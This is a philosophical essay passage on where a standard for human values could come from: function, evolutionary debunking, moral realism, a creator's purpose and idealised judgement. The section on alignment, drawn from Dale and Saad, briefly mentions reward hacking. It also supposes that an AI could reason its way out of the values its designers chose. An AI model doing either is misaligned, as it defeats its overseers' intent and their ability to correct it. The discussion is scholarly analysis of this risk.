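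Foot answered that we shouldn't expect morality to serve some other goal, such as satisfying the wolf's desires. She compared it with prudence. A person who ruins her health for a trivial pleasure is acting unreasonably even if she doesn't care about her future at the time, and Foot thought that someone who breaks a promise for a trivial gain is unreasonable too. If the wolf agrees that it has most reason to join the hunt but still asks why it should, we have no further reason to give it.

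This may be right about promises, but it doesn't show that promises matter because of the human form of life. His servant's trust gave Miklouho-Maclay a reason not to take the photograph, and he could see that reason without any view about what human beings in general need.

Thompson also replied that we know the human form from the inside, because we live it, and not only by watching people as a zoologist would. When a person sees that she must keep her word, her seeing it is part of how humans live, so she isn't consulting a fact about some species. This gives the standard more authority but makes it less independent of our own convictions. If those convictions help determine what the human form includes, we can use the form to correct one eccentric person, but it is harder to see how we could use it to correct convictions that nearly everyone shares.

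### A remedy for quarrels

Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) looks for the standard in what ethics does for people. Kitcher begins with our ancestors, who lived in small bands much as chimpanzees do. They were capable of altruism, which for Kitcher means adjusting what you want because you see what someone else wants. But their altruism was unreliable. A man might share meat with an ally one day and keep it from him the next. Such failures strained the band, and its members had to spend a lot of time making peace, as chimpanzees do by grooming one another.

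Kitcher thinks ethics began when people became able to make rules for themselves and follow them. Philosophers call this ability normative guidance, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* defines as being motivated by norms through judgements about how people ought to act. This ability let people agree while calm on what to do when tempers rose. Much of this history is conjecture, since nobody can observe the first rules, but Kitcher needs only its outline.

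The rules could have a function without a designer. Suppose a band starts sharing all large kills because a respected hunter dreamt that the animals wanted it. Quarrels become rarer, the band stays together, and its neighbours copy the rule. The rule makes up for people's limited altruism, which helps explain why the bands keep it, though nobody adopted it for that reason. This explanation resembles the one for hearts, with copying in place of inheritance. Kitcher puts more weight on the problem itself, which can exist before anyone recognises it.

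Rules can then be better or worse. A rule that gives a share only to the hunter's relatives leaves most failures of altruism in place. Kitcher similarly counts the abolition of slavery as progress because slave-owners had ignored what the people they enslaved wanted. Many slave-owners sincerely believed slavery was right, but on Kitcher's account they were wrong by a standard they had neither set nor accepted. The standard is therefore independent of any one person's values, but not of everyone's, since a failure of altruism is a failure to respond to what somebody wants.

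The content is less certain than it looks. Sharing meat satisfies other people's wants, which reduces quarrels and so helps the band survive. As with the frog's tongue, we can't determine from the history which of these effects to call the function. If the function is to prevent quarrels, a tyrant who terrifies everyone into silence fulfills it well. Kitcher can reply that the tyrant's subjects still have wants that he ignores, so the original problem remains. That is a good answer if the function is to remedy failures of altruism, but a critic could describe the same history and say that the function is to prevent quarrels.

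People have also acquired new aims since they lived in small bands, such as painting, exploring and raising children in their own way. Kitcher accepts that ethics takes on new functions as people's wants develop, and that these can conflict with its original function. If so, it is unclear why the original function should have any special claim. For example, the earliest writing in Mesopotamia mostly recorded quantities of goods such as grain, but people don't consider poetry a misuse of writing.

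Kitcher gives priority to the original function of ethics because the problem it arose to solve is still with us. Billions of people now affect one another's lives, and many of them have wants that go unanswered. This is an excellent reason to keep working on the problem, but it would be just as good if ethics had begun for a different purpose. Its force comes from the people whose wants we ignore, not from the problem's age. So Kitcher's standard has authority for anyone who cares about those people or has to live with them. A tyrant who does neither has failed at what ethics is for, but it is hard to show that he himself has made a mistake.

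### Truths that depend on nobody

Moral realists want a standard that applies even to the tyrant. In *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, Schechter describes a strong form of realism in which the fundamental moral facts don't depend on our minds, language or social practices, though other moral facts may. For example, you should bring vanilla ice cream to your friends' party partly because they detest strawberry. But a more basic fact, perhaps that other people's pleasure matters, would be true whatever anyone felt about it. Schechter adds that only a few of the many coherent ways of judging conduct are correct.

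Such truths would by definition be independent of human values. Falling short of them would also seem to count as a mistake, since a person who values cruelty would be wrong about what is valuable. But it is hard to see how anyone could find out what these truths are.

Gilbert Harman raised a version of this difficulty in 1977. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and believes that a proton has gone by, the proton helps explain the belief. When someone sees children setting fire to a cat and judges it wrong, her psychology and upbringing seem to explain the judgement completely. A moral fact that depends on nobody's mind adds nothing to the explanation. Schechter notes that a realist might defend belief in moral facts on other grounds. We would still need to explain how our judgements came to match those facts.

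### Drifting to Bermuda

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, sharpened the problem by asking where our values came from. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on them. Most people think that they have reason to do what would help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. They could in principle have believed the opposite. But creatures that sought out danger and attacked their young would soon have died out, and our beliefs are much what we would expect if selection had shaped them.

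Street thinks that natural selection acted on simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that people inherit these rather than whole moral judgements. People later put some of these tendencies into words and rejected others. She claims that if the tendencies had been very different, the judgements would have been too. If we had evolved more like lions, for example, females might not hold it against a male that he had killed their young.

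Realists must then decide whether selection's influence on our values has any connection with the independent moral truths. If they say it has none, our ancestors were like someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Selection could have led them to the moral truths only by luck. So many sets of values are possible that the luck would have to be extraordinary, and we should conclude that most of our values are probably mistaken.

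One reply is that reflection can correct our values. People have thought hard about their values for thousands of years and have changed many of them. Street agrees that reflection has had a great influence, but she points out that we can test a value only against other values and the facts. If most of the values we began with were wrong, we have been using mistaken values to correct mistaken values, which won't bring us any closer to the right ones.

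Realists could instead answer that there is a connection between natural selection and moral truth. Street thinks they must then claim that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths, as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast. She calls this the tracking account. Her rival explanation, the adaptive link account, is that certain values helped our ancestors because they led to useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. Feeling that you should help someone who has helped you is useful, as is pulling your hand away from a hot surface, and neither reaction requires an independent moral truth.

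Street argues that the adaptive link account is a better scientific explanation than the tracking account. It is simpler, since it leaves out the moral truths. It is also clearer about why the values were useful. Noticing a fire or a predator helps an animal avoid injury, but a moral truth of the realist's kind can't injure anyone. The adaptive link account also explains more, including why people everywhere tend to favour members of their own group, who were more likely than outsiders to be relatives or to return favours. The tracking account can't explain this tendency, at least for those of us who think it is a mistake.

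Realists who identify goodness with a natural property, as we identify water with H₂O, can also reply that our ancestors might have learned to detect it as they learned to detect fires. Street answers that we can only work out which property it is from the values we already have, whose reliability is in question. The same problem arises for Foot. Even if zoologists agreed on how humans live, we would be relying on our existing values in deciding that living that way is what makes a human life good.

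Street describes her evolutionary premises as speculation, though she thinks their outline is secure. Someone could accept less of the first premise if they believe that culture has shaped our values much more than genes have. This would help realists only if culture were better than selection at leading people to moral truths, and realists would also have to explain why it was.

Pain looks like the best case for realism, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street replies that this depends on what pain is. If it is a sensation that people might enjoy, as they enjoy the pressure of a massage, then it isn't obviously bad for someone who enjoys it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature feels an urge to be rid of it, then the creature's attitude is part of what makes it bad. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation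 but no longer mind it. Her argument is persuasive about these patients, but a realist could still hold that an experience someone does mind is bad for reasons that don't depend on anyone's further opinion of it.

### A storm and a barometer

David Enoch, a moral realist, thinks that Street overlooked another kind of connection. Low pressure explains both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows, though the barometer doesn't cause the storm or need to detect it. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) proposes a similar explanation of how our values could match the moral truth, and compares it to a pre-established harmony.

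The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarizes the argument step by step. Selection pushed our ancestors towards values that helped them survive and reproduce. If survival is generally good, values that lead people to protect their lives and care for their children will tend to lead them to good things. Selection could therefore push values in roughly the right direction without responding to moral truth.

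Enoch's argument doesn't require survival to be the highest good, or good in every case. He thinks it may matter mainly because other good things require it. He also thinks people make many moral mistakes, so he only has to explain a fairly loose match between our values and the truth. Once people had roughly reliable values, in his view, they could improve them by removing inconsistencies and drawing analogies.

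It still seems lucky that what selection favoured happens to be good. Enoch replies that selection could hardly have favoured anything very different from survival and reproduction. He also points out that his account replaces many coincidences, one for each true moral belief, with a single one. That is an improvement, though the remaining coincidence is large.

The more serious objection is that Enoch relies on a moral belief he isn't entitled to assume. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, quotes his assumption that survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good". This is the kind of belief that selection would have given us whether or not it was true. A lion capable of reasoning could likewise assume that it is good for the strongest male to father every cub, observe that selection has led lions to value this,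 and conclude that lions are reliable about morality.

Klenk also explains why we can't dismiss the reply simply because it is circular. Any explanation of why our beliefs about a subject are reliable has to assume that some of them are true. For example, we couldn't show that our eyesight is good without trusting some of what we have seen. He considers Andrew Moon's case of a pill that ruins the thinking of 95% of the people who take it. Moon argues that if a trustworthy scientist told you beforehand that you were immune, you may go on trusting your own thinking after you take it.

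Klenk doubts even this, because someone who wasn't immune might seem to remember the same conversation. The moral case is worse, because you heard from the scientist before you took the pill, whereas nobody formed a moral view before evolution had influenced her. Klenk concludes that realists can't use Moon's reply. Enoch has therefore shown that our values could be roughly right if realism is true, but he hasn't given a doubter any reason to think that they are. His account still matters, because Street had argued that none was available.

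### Ought and its twin

Knowing the moral truth might not settle what to do either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, grants that there are mind-independent truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them. Suppose one such truth is that we ought to kill one person to save five. Suppose also that another community uses a slightly different notion, ought-twin, and that they ought-twin not to kill the one. Neither they nor we have the facts wrong, but we still disagree about what to do.

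Anyone who understood both "ought" and "ought-twin" would have to decide which to follow. We ought to do what we ought, but we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin. Even if one notion fit the structure of the world more neatly, that wouldn't settle the choice. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund, in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. If one community's favourites shared a chemical element, that wouldn't show that the community had better taste.

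Clarke-Doane's argument is a problem for more than moral realism. The rational wolf raised much the same question about the needs of wolves, and someone could raise it about the function of ethics or even the wishes of a robot's designer. So the argument doesn't show that moral truth has less authority than the designer's wishes, since the test was only whether falling short counts as a mistake. But many realists hoped moral truth would settle what to do for anyone who knew it, and no fact can do that if Clarke-Doane is right.

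### Correct, intended and specified goals

These disputes affect what people should try to build into AI systems. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish the goal designers specify from the goal they intend, and both from the correct goal. Reward hacking exploits differences between the specified goal and the intended one. Even if designers specified exactly what they intended, the intended goal could still differ from the correct one.

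An argument that evolution has undermined some human value concerns this second gap. Dale and Saad compare it to learning that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your grounds for it. Some philosophers have argued this way about particular values, including egoism, the wish for retribution and the preference for our own species. Street's argument is far broader, and if something like it is sound, the designers may not have even a reasonable guess at the correct goal. Telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't avoid the problem, because that decision also rests on a value.

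Street herself avoids the problem by holding that values depend on our attitudes. Dale and Saad warn that this doesn't protect every value. Suppose what is right for a person is whatever she would accept after fully informed reflection, and she now thinks wasting food is always wrong. If learning how that belief evolved would lead her to drop it, its evolutionary history counts against it even on this view. The preference for one's own group may be vulnerable in the same way.

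Dale and Saad expect capable AI systems to encounter these arguments whatever their designers do. A system that had never encountered one in training might change its values when it did. Training it to accept them all would be no safer, since it might give up loyalty to friends and family along with hostility to outsiders. It could also apply the same reasoning to its own values, because it would know that people had chosen them and that people often influence others' values in ways that have little to do with truth. The system would then see its designers' intention much as Street sees natural selection.

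Dale and Saad recommend that systems err on the side of changing their values too little in response to such arguments, because people can correct excessive caution later but may not be able to correct a catastrophe. One suggestion is a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. This is sensible if waiting is safe, though Dale and Saad accept that in some situations, such as driving on a motorway, it isn't. The proposal would limit the damage from not knowing the correct goal, but it doesn't help anyone find that goal.

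### Nobody to ask

Because none of the three views relies on anyone's intention, their standards can be used to judge intentions. A burglar's wishes could set the standard for his robot, just as the designer's wishes did for the cleaning robot, but Foot, Kitcher and the realists can all find fault with the burglar. Their standards could also cover cases that nobody has thought about.

| Standard | Independence | Content | Authority |
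|---|---|---|---|
| Human form of life | Clear if we observe it from outside, weaker if we know it from within | Fairly clear about promises, unclear about hostility to outsiders | Open to the rational wolf's question |
| Function of ethics | From each person's values, but not from everyone's | Clear when a want goes unanswered, less so when wants conflict | Strong for people who care about the problem |
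| Moral truth | Complete | Possibly complete, but we may be unable to know it | A mistake by definition, though perhaps not decisive about what to do |

If nobody intended the standard for human values, we lose the option of asking someone about unclear cases. When it was unclear whether the robot should spare the vase, we could describe the case to its designer. We have to rely partly on values we already hold to find out whether hostility to outsiders belongs to the human form, whether a new rule serves the function of ethics, or whether survival is good. This doesn't show that the standards are unreal, since people were wrong about the stars for a long time with nobody to ask. But astronomers could check their beliefs against observations that didn't depend on what they hoped to find, and it is unclear what someone could check her values against in the same way.

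## If a creator made us for a purpose, would that purpose be the standard?

If a creator made human beings for a purpose, the creator would know what they are for, as the maker of a paper-knife does in Jean-Paul Sartre's example. A creator is the closest counterpart to the cleaning robot's designer because, unlike natural selection or moral truth, it could have intentions. Whether one exists is a separate dispute, but we can suppose that one does and ask whether people who pursued something other than its purpose would be making a mistake.

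### Inclinations from God

Thomas Aquinas gave the best-known positive answer in the thirteenth century. In *The Different Kinds of Law*, a section of his *Summa Theologiae*, he describes law as what a ruler's practical reason dictates for a whole community. If God governs the universe, then God's plan for governing it is a law. Aquinas calls it the eternal law, because God doesn't think of things one after another in time.

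According to Aquinas, everything shares in the eternal law by having inclinations towards its own proper acts and ends. An acorn tends to become an oak without knowing it. People have inclinations too, but they can also recognise what is good and provide for themselves and others, so they take some part in God's government of the world. Aquinas calls their share in the eternal law natural law.

A later question, *Of the Natural Law*, explains how inclinations guide conduct. The first precept of natural law is that people should pursue good and avoid evil. Through reason, people naturally understand that the things they are naturally inclined towards are good, so the other precepts follow the order of the inclinations. People tend to preserve their lives, as everything tends to go on existing. Like other animals, they mate and bring up their young. Because they have reason, they are also inclined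 to live in society and to seek the truth about God. A sin is an act against the eternal law, so a sinner departs from the end that her maker gave her.

God's plan would be independent of what anyone values. It would also cover more than any human designer's intention, because a creator who knows everything would have considered every case, including those like the vase, which the robot's designer had never thought about.

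The inclinations are harder to use as a guide, because people are also inclined to take revenge and to steal. Aquinas answers that an inclination belongs to natural law only so far as reason rules it. This is sensible, but people must then use reason to decide which inclinations express the plan. Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, rejects as a misreading the common view that, for Aquinas, God has written a command to do good in each person's conscience and people then study human nature to learn what the command covers. In his view the first precept is where all practical thinking starts, and someone can see that knowledge is worth having without first learning that anybody ordered her to pursue it. If he is right, God's purpose may explain why knowledge attracts people, but they have a reason to pursue it whether or not they have heard of that purpose.

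### Whose mistake would it be?

The covered sensor was the designer's mistake, but an all-knowing, all-powerful creator doesn't write faulty rules. So if people depart from such a creator's purpose, either the creator planned the departure or the people are at fault.

Some critics think the idea that God made us for a purpose is incoherent, because a God whose plan depends on people's cooperation needs their help and so isn't all-powerful. Metz (2000), in *Could God's purpose be the source of life's meaning?*, replies that even an all-powerful being can't do what is logically impossible, and that making someone *freely* choose to act well may be logically impossible. On this view, God could want people to be good, leave the choice to them and be disappointed.

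Metz argues that it could be rational to create a universe for the sake of something that might not happen, because the gamble could be worth it. Suppose a world of free people has a 60% chance of turning out well and is worth 100 if it does, while a world of contented automata is certain to be worth 40. Even if the free world is worth nothing when it turns out badly, its expected value is 60, which is higher than that of the automata world.

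This clears the creator of blame, but it also means that the comparison with the robot can't show by itself that a woman who ignores her creator's purpose has made a mistake of her own. The designer's wish for a clean room shows that something went wrong in the design, but it gives the robot no reason to clean. We would still have to explain why the creator's purpose gives the woman a reason to follow it.

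### Eyes designed to hurt

Alvin Plantinga argues that people who talk about hearts and eyes "working properly" already assume a plan. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he uses the term "design plan" for the way a thing is supposed to work. The plan specifies how the thing responds to different circumstances and what each response is for. When the body overheats, it sweats to cool down. Things also do much that isn't part of their plan. Plantinga imagines designing a refrigerator that happens to squawk when a screwdriver touches one of its wires. The squawk is a by-product because he didn't intend it. In the same way, we count a heart's pumping as part of its plan but its thumping as a by-product.

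Plantinga at first allows that undirected evolution might have given us design plans, but he later argues that no naturalistic theory can account for them. If he is right, anyone who believes that hearts can malfunction has grounds for believing in a designer.

In *Intelligent Design and Selective History*, Graham examines Plantinga's main counterexample to selection-based theories of function. A Hitler-like ruler has his scientists give some of his victims a mutation that leaves them almost blind and makes it agony to open their eyes. His thugs kill the victims who lack the mutation, so it spreads over the generations. A selection-based theory seems to imply that the function of these eyes is now to cause pain, and that they work properly when they hurt. Plantinga finds this absurd.

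Graham doubts that people in such a state would go on having children, but his better reply uses Plantinga's own account of design. Plantinga accepts that a thing acquires a new design plan when somebody redesigns it, as he might turn his refrigerator into a food warmer by reversing a circuit. The ruler's scientists have redesigned the eyes, so the eyes work properly according to the new plan and badly according to the old one. Graham thinks natural selection also gives things purposes, through selected-effect functions, and that the same reasoning applies to these. If a burst of radiation had caused the mutation by chance, the eyes might acquire a new function over time, but they would still fail at what selection first preserved human eyes for.

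The reply seems to me sufficient to block the inference from malfunction to a designer, though not to show that there is no designer.

A doctor who repaired the eyes would defeat their designers' purpose, but nobody would think that she or her patient had made a mistake. A defender of the creator's authority could reply that the ruler had tampered with an earlier and better plan. But if he had made his victims from nothing, they would have no earlier plan to appeal to, and they would still have every reason to want eyes that didn't hurt.

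### Good because God intended it?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question arises about a creator's intentions. The creator might have intended people to be kind because kindness is good, or kindness might be good because the creator intended it.

If a creator intended us to be kind because kindness is good, then kindness was good before the creator intended anything. The creator might be a perfect guide to what is good, as a doctor may be an excellent guide to health, but the standard would be goodness, not the creator's intention. If kindness is instead good because the creator intended it, then cruelty would have been good if the creator had intended that. Calling the creator's purposes good would then mean only that they were the creator's.

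Robert Adams, an American philosopher, replied in the 1970s that an act is wrong when it is contrary to the commands of a *loving* God. A creator who commanded cruelty for its own sake wouldn't be loving, so on Adams's theory disobeying wouldn't be wrong. In *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999) he separated goodness from obligation. In his account, God is the standard of goodness, and other things are good by resembling God. Obligations come from relationships in which one party can reasonably demand something of another. There are many good ways to spend a Saturday, but someone may be obliged to spend it helping a friend move because the friend has asked and once did the same for her.

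Adams's theory handles commands to be cruel by requiring that God be loving. But love qualifies God to give commands only because being loving is good, and no command made it good. Adams accepts this and locates the goodness in God's nature instead of God's will. A critic can then ask what makes God's nature good. Adams answers that God is what people were talking about all along when they called things good, and he compares this to the discovery that water is H₂O. Whether or not this answer succeeds, on his view our maker's intention has authority only if the maker is good.

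Mark Murphy is more doubtful about a creator's authority. In *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002), he argued that even a perfect God doesn't automatically have authority over the people God has made. They have decisive reason to place themselves under God's rule, but they come under it only by choosing to let God's decisions replace their own. His later book *God and Moral Law* (2011) tries to avoid both halves of Socrates's question by arguing that God and human nature explain what people ought to do only together. If so, a creator couldn't make cruelty good for human beings simply by deciding that it was, and would have to make a different sort of creature instead.

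### Cutlets

Kurt Baier, an Austrian-born philosopher, thought there would be something wrong with being made for a purpose even if the purpose itself were acceptable. In his 1957 lecture *The Meaning of Life*, he distinguished a person's purposes, which are what she is trying to do, from a tool's purpose, which is what it is for. We don't insult a dog by saying it isn't a sheepdog. But if a guest at a garden party asks a man in livery "What are you for?", he treats the man as a gadget or a slave. Baier thought that religion does this to everyone by regarding a human being as "a divine artefact". In his view, people who stop believing in a creator lose only the tool's kind of purpose, and can have as many purposes of their own as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* mentions several attempts to explain the significance of the whole human race without a god.

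Metz, who quotes Baier at length, thinks the insult depends on how the creator assigns the purpose. A God who threatened people with eternal damnation would be coercing them, since in Metz's view no finite act deserves an infinite punishment. Offering heaven is less of a problem. Offering a starving woman food in exchange for a kidney is exploitative, but offering it in exchange for part-time work at a soup kitchen is not obviously so. A creator could also make a request instead of giving an order. Metz imagines a father telling his adult daughter that he raised her so that there would be another good person in the world, and that he hopes she will share this aim.

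The father's remark isn't degrading. But if his daughter turns out to be cruel, she goes wrong because cruelty is wrong, and she would have gone wrong in the same way if he had never considered the matter. If he had raised her to be a dentist, she could disappoint him by becoming a plumber without making any mistake.

According to Lacey's *The meaning of life* (2001), Robert Nozick asked in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) whether people would be satisfied to learn that their part in God's plan was as trivial as mending a slightly leaky tap. They might even exist to provide food for important travellers between galaxies. Nagel's *The Absurd* (1971) had used a similar case, in which humans have been bred to feed creatures who enjoy human flesh.

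Nagel imagined us discovering that we were being raised as food for other creatures. He thought this wouldn't make our lives meaningful, because we still wouldn't know what made those creatures' lives significant. And though our lives would matter to them, it isn't clear how that could make our lives matter to us. He conceded that service to God is supposed to be different, because believers expect to share in God's glory, whereas a chicken doesn't share in the glory of coq au vin. But he thought that people can step back and question any larger purpose, including God's, just as they can question the purposes of their own lives. Nozick similarly thought that linking a life to something larger only raises the same question about the larger thing, unless there is something unlimited that nobody could view from outside.

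Nagel and Nozick were asking what would make life meaningful, not whether anyone is in error. Swinburne (2016), in *The Meaning of Life*, likewise separates the purpose anyone had in making humans from what would give their lives meaning. But the example also applies to error. If the breeders intended everyone to be plump by the age of 30, a thin woman who runs away completely defeats their intention, yet she hasn't made a mistake. The purpose she was bred for is definite and doesn't depend on what she values, so it fails as a standard only because it has no authority over her.

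### What making someone doesn't supply

The most obvious condition to add is that the purpose must be good. If a creator made people to look after the sick, they have a reason to do it, but they would have the same reason if a stranger had suggested it. A good creator's wishes would matter more where several lives are equally good. A woman equally suited to nursing and music might believe that God wants her to be a nurse. God's intention would then decide between two equally good lives, but we still need to know why it should decide for her.

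Gratitude is one possible reason to treat a creator's purpose as the standard. In "Duty and the Will of God" (1974), Richard Swinburne argued that people owe something to their benefactors, as grown children do to parents who brought them up well, and that a creator who gave them everything is their greatest benefactor. This is plausible within limits. A surgeon who saves someone's life can expect thanks, and perhaps a favour, but can't choose the patient's career. The debt also depends on the gift. People bred for meat would owe their breeders very little, even if they had enjoyed their lives until they were slaughtered.

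John Locke appealed to ownership, writing in 1689 that people belong to God because they are "his property, whose workmanship they are". He denied that parents own their children on the same grounds, since parents don't know how to put together a child's body and only set off a process that God designed. His reasoning implies that an engineer who knew how to build a person, and built one from raw materials, would own that person. Locke could answer that the engineer didn't make the atoms, but it is hard to believe that the person's freedom depends on who did. Nozick had written in an earlier book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that a person who exists has claims even against makers who created him in order to violate those claims.

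Murphy's solution is that a person can't consent to her own creation but can accept its purpose afterwards. This explains better than the other solutions how the purpose could bind her in particular. A nun who has vowed obedience can still be wrong about what she ought to do today, because the standard she adopted doesn't change with her wishes. But its authority now comes partly from her vow, so someone who has made no such commitment isn't bound in the same way.

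If a creator is good, has given people good lives, and has a purpose for them that they have accepted, there is a strong case that they would be making a mistake to ignore that purpose. But none of these added conditions follows from the fact that the creator made them, and a friend could meet all three.

### Makers who aren't gods

The creator of a simulated world need not have the other divine attributes. Suppose a graduate student simulates a city to study traffic jams, and its inhabitants are conscious. They discover her notes, where she wrote that their purpose is to sit in traffic. The philosopher David Chalmers observed in *Reality+* (2022) that a simulator might have made our world, and might know and control nearly everything in it, without being especially wise or good. He didn't think such a being would deserve worship.

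The notes make the student's intention clear, but a driver who decides to take the train has made no mistake, although she may have spoiled the experiment. If the student would switch off the city unless everybody drove, people would have good reason to drive, but it would be the same kind of reason a mugger gives his victims. If the student were studying traffic to get ambulances to patients faster, people might reasonably choose to help, but they would be doing so for the patients' sake.

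Parents also create people, and they may soon be able to choose more of their children's traits. Metz considers a couple who have a child mainly because they want a musician in the family. He thinks their motive might be disrespectful even if they never push her into music. He constructs a stricter principle on Baier's behalf, that the only respectful purpose in creating a person is for her to pursue her own purposes, but he rejects it. Creating someone in the hope that she will be good needn't disrespect her freedom.

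Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, objected to designing children in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). An adolescent can argue with the expectations her parents raised her with and eventually reject them, but she can't do the same with a decision they made about her genes before she existed. Habermas feared that she would be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who had designed her. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

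No child chooses her genes, and a musical ear may feel the same whether it came from a laboratory or from luck. Habermas answers that if it came from luck, no one gave it to her with expectations. That is true, but his worry also presupposes that her parents' purpose doesn't rightly govern her. If their purpose were the standard for her life, a daughter who gave up the piano would be mistaken, and her parents would have done her a kindness by making the standard so clear. Habermas fears that she will feel bound by a purpose that has no such authority.

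In his zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Alfred Mele imagines a far more exact designer. A goddess called Diana lives in a universe where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom and places it in a woman because she wants a certain thing done thirty years later. She has worked out that the egg will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do it after careful, sane deliberation.

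Mele uses the story to set out an argument about free will. Because of how Diana produced him, Ernie isn't responsible for what he does. But he doesn't differ in any relevant way from people who grow from ordinary eggs in a deterministic universe, so they aren't responsible either. Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism usually reject the first step and say Ernie is as responsible as anyone else with the same character who reasons in the same way.

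Both sides can agree that Diana's plan makes no difference to Ernie's body, his character or the quality of his thinking. Suppose she wants him to sell his house. If he learned about her the night before the sale, he would have the same reasons to sell as before. If Diana had miscalculated and he kept the house, *she* would have failed, but he might have made an excellent decision. One could reply that a thing's origins can change its status without changing what is inside it, as a company's choice determined which coins Dennett's vending machine was right to accept. In that sense, selling the house is Ernie's purpose. But Ernie, unlike the machine, needs a reason to fulfill his purpose.

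### How could anyone find out?

Metz doubts whether the God of traditional theology could have a purpose. He argues that the best reason to think only God could make life meaningful is that God has qualities found nowhere else, such as existing outside time and never changing. But a being that never changes doesn't seem able to set a goal and pursue it. Metz offers this argument tentatively, and *Defending the Purpose Theory of Meaning in Life* (Poettcker 2015) argues against him that fulfilling a God-given purpose is what makes a life meaningful. Aquinas would not have seen a difficulty, since he held that God's government has no end beyond God, so God isn't waiting for any result. If Metz is right, though, such a creator may be no more like the robot's designer than natural selection is.

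If a creator had a purpose for us, we would need some way to learn it. Aquinas wrote in *Question 93* that only the blessed in heaven know the eternal law as it is in itself, and that everyone else knows it through its effects, as someone who can't look at the sun knows it by its rays. We can study human beings and try to infer what their maker wanted, but Plantinga's example of the squawking refrigerator shows why that is difficult. An engineer who found the refrigerator in a ditch couldn't be sure whether the squawk was an alarm or an accident. Similarly, a creator might have intended the pleasure of sex as a gift in its own right, or only as an inducement to have children.

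People who agree about the creator can still disagree about such cases, even with much the same scriptures and the same human nature as evidence. In 1930 the bishops of the Anglican Communion accepted contraception in some circumstances. In 1968 Pope Paul VI reaffirmed in *Humanae Vitae* that it is contrary to natural law.

Aquinas thought revelation was necessary partly because human judgement is so uncertain that different peoples make contrary laws. But people who claim revelations also contradict one another. Christians hold that Christ's law completes the law of Moses, most Jews deny that anything has superseded the Torah, and Muslims regard the Qur'an as God's final message. Aquinas explained the difference between the laws of Moses and Christ by comparing God to a father who gives different orders to children and adults. On this account, a single intention could produce different instructions.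 But any later prophet can use the same explanation to set aside an earlier command, which makes the intention harder to infer.

The creator's intention may still be precise. Metz points out that utilitarianism may be a good moral theory even though it is extremely hard to know which action will have the best results, and he thinks a divine purpose could likewise be correct even if we don't know what it is. The standard would then be complete, but people could use very little of it. Most revelations condemn murder, for example, but people usually already believed what revelations agree on, and a believer has to choose between revelations that conflict.

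Many people decide which revelations to accept partly by asking what a good creator could want. In the Book of Genesis, God orders Abraham to sacrifice his son. Immanuel Kant wrote in 1798 that Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. Most believers today would give the same advice to a father who heard such a voice. A revelation that passes this test can still correct many of a person's values, but it can hardly correct the convictions she used to test it, since she would have rejected it if it had contradicted them.

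## Could a person's idealised judgement be the standard?

A believer who tests a revelation against her own convictions relies on her own judgement, and she may ask how far to trust it. People sometimes want things out of ignorance, haste or bad temper and are later glad they didn't get them. Many philosophers have therefore proposed measuring a person's values against her idealised judgement, which is what she would value after improvements such as full information, clear reasoning and enough time to reflect. Her actual values would then approximate her idealised judgement as a proxy reward approximates the true reward. The two would usually agree, and where they differed, her actual values would be wrong.

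Simple cases make the proposal attractive, and the philosopher Don Loeb gives several in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995). A thirsty man stops wanting a drink once he learns that it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting this on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, the information seems to have improved the desire.

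The proposal also explains how people could be wrong about what to value even if no god or moral law existed. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) criticises a cruder view, on which an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, any moral attitude would be right for you simply because you held it, so you could never make moral progress and would have no reason to reflect.

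### Six improved judges

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick discussed a version of the idea in 1874. Roderick Firth, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith later developed it in different ways. Yudkowsky adapted it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to choose a goal for a superintelligent AI.

| | Who judges | What we improve |
|---|---|---|
| Firth, 1952 | An observer who could be anyone | Knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions, is consistent |
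| Brandt, 1979 | The person herself | Brings the relevant available facts to mind vividly and repeatedly |
| Railton, 1986 | The person, advising her actual self | Has full and vivid information and makes no mistakes in reasoning |
| Lewis, 1989 | The speaker and people like her | Imagines the options as fully as possible |
| Smith, 1994 | The person, considering her actual situation | Has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and the most coherent desires |
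| Yudkowsky, 2004 | Humanity | Knows more, thinks faster, is closer to what people wish they were, has grown up together for longer |

Firth's theory is about right and wrong, and his observer has no personal attachments. That may be an advantage in a judge, but a woman choosing a husband could reasonably doubt that someone without passions would give her the best advice. The later philosophers mostly appeal to the judgement of an improved version of the person whose values are in question.

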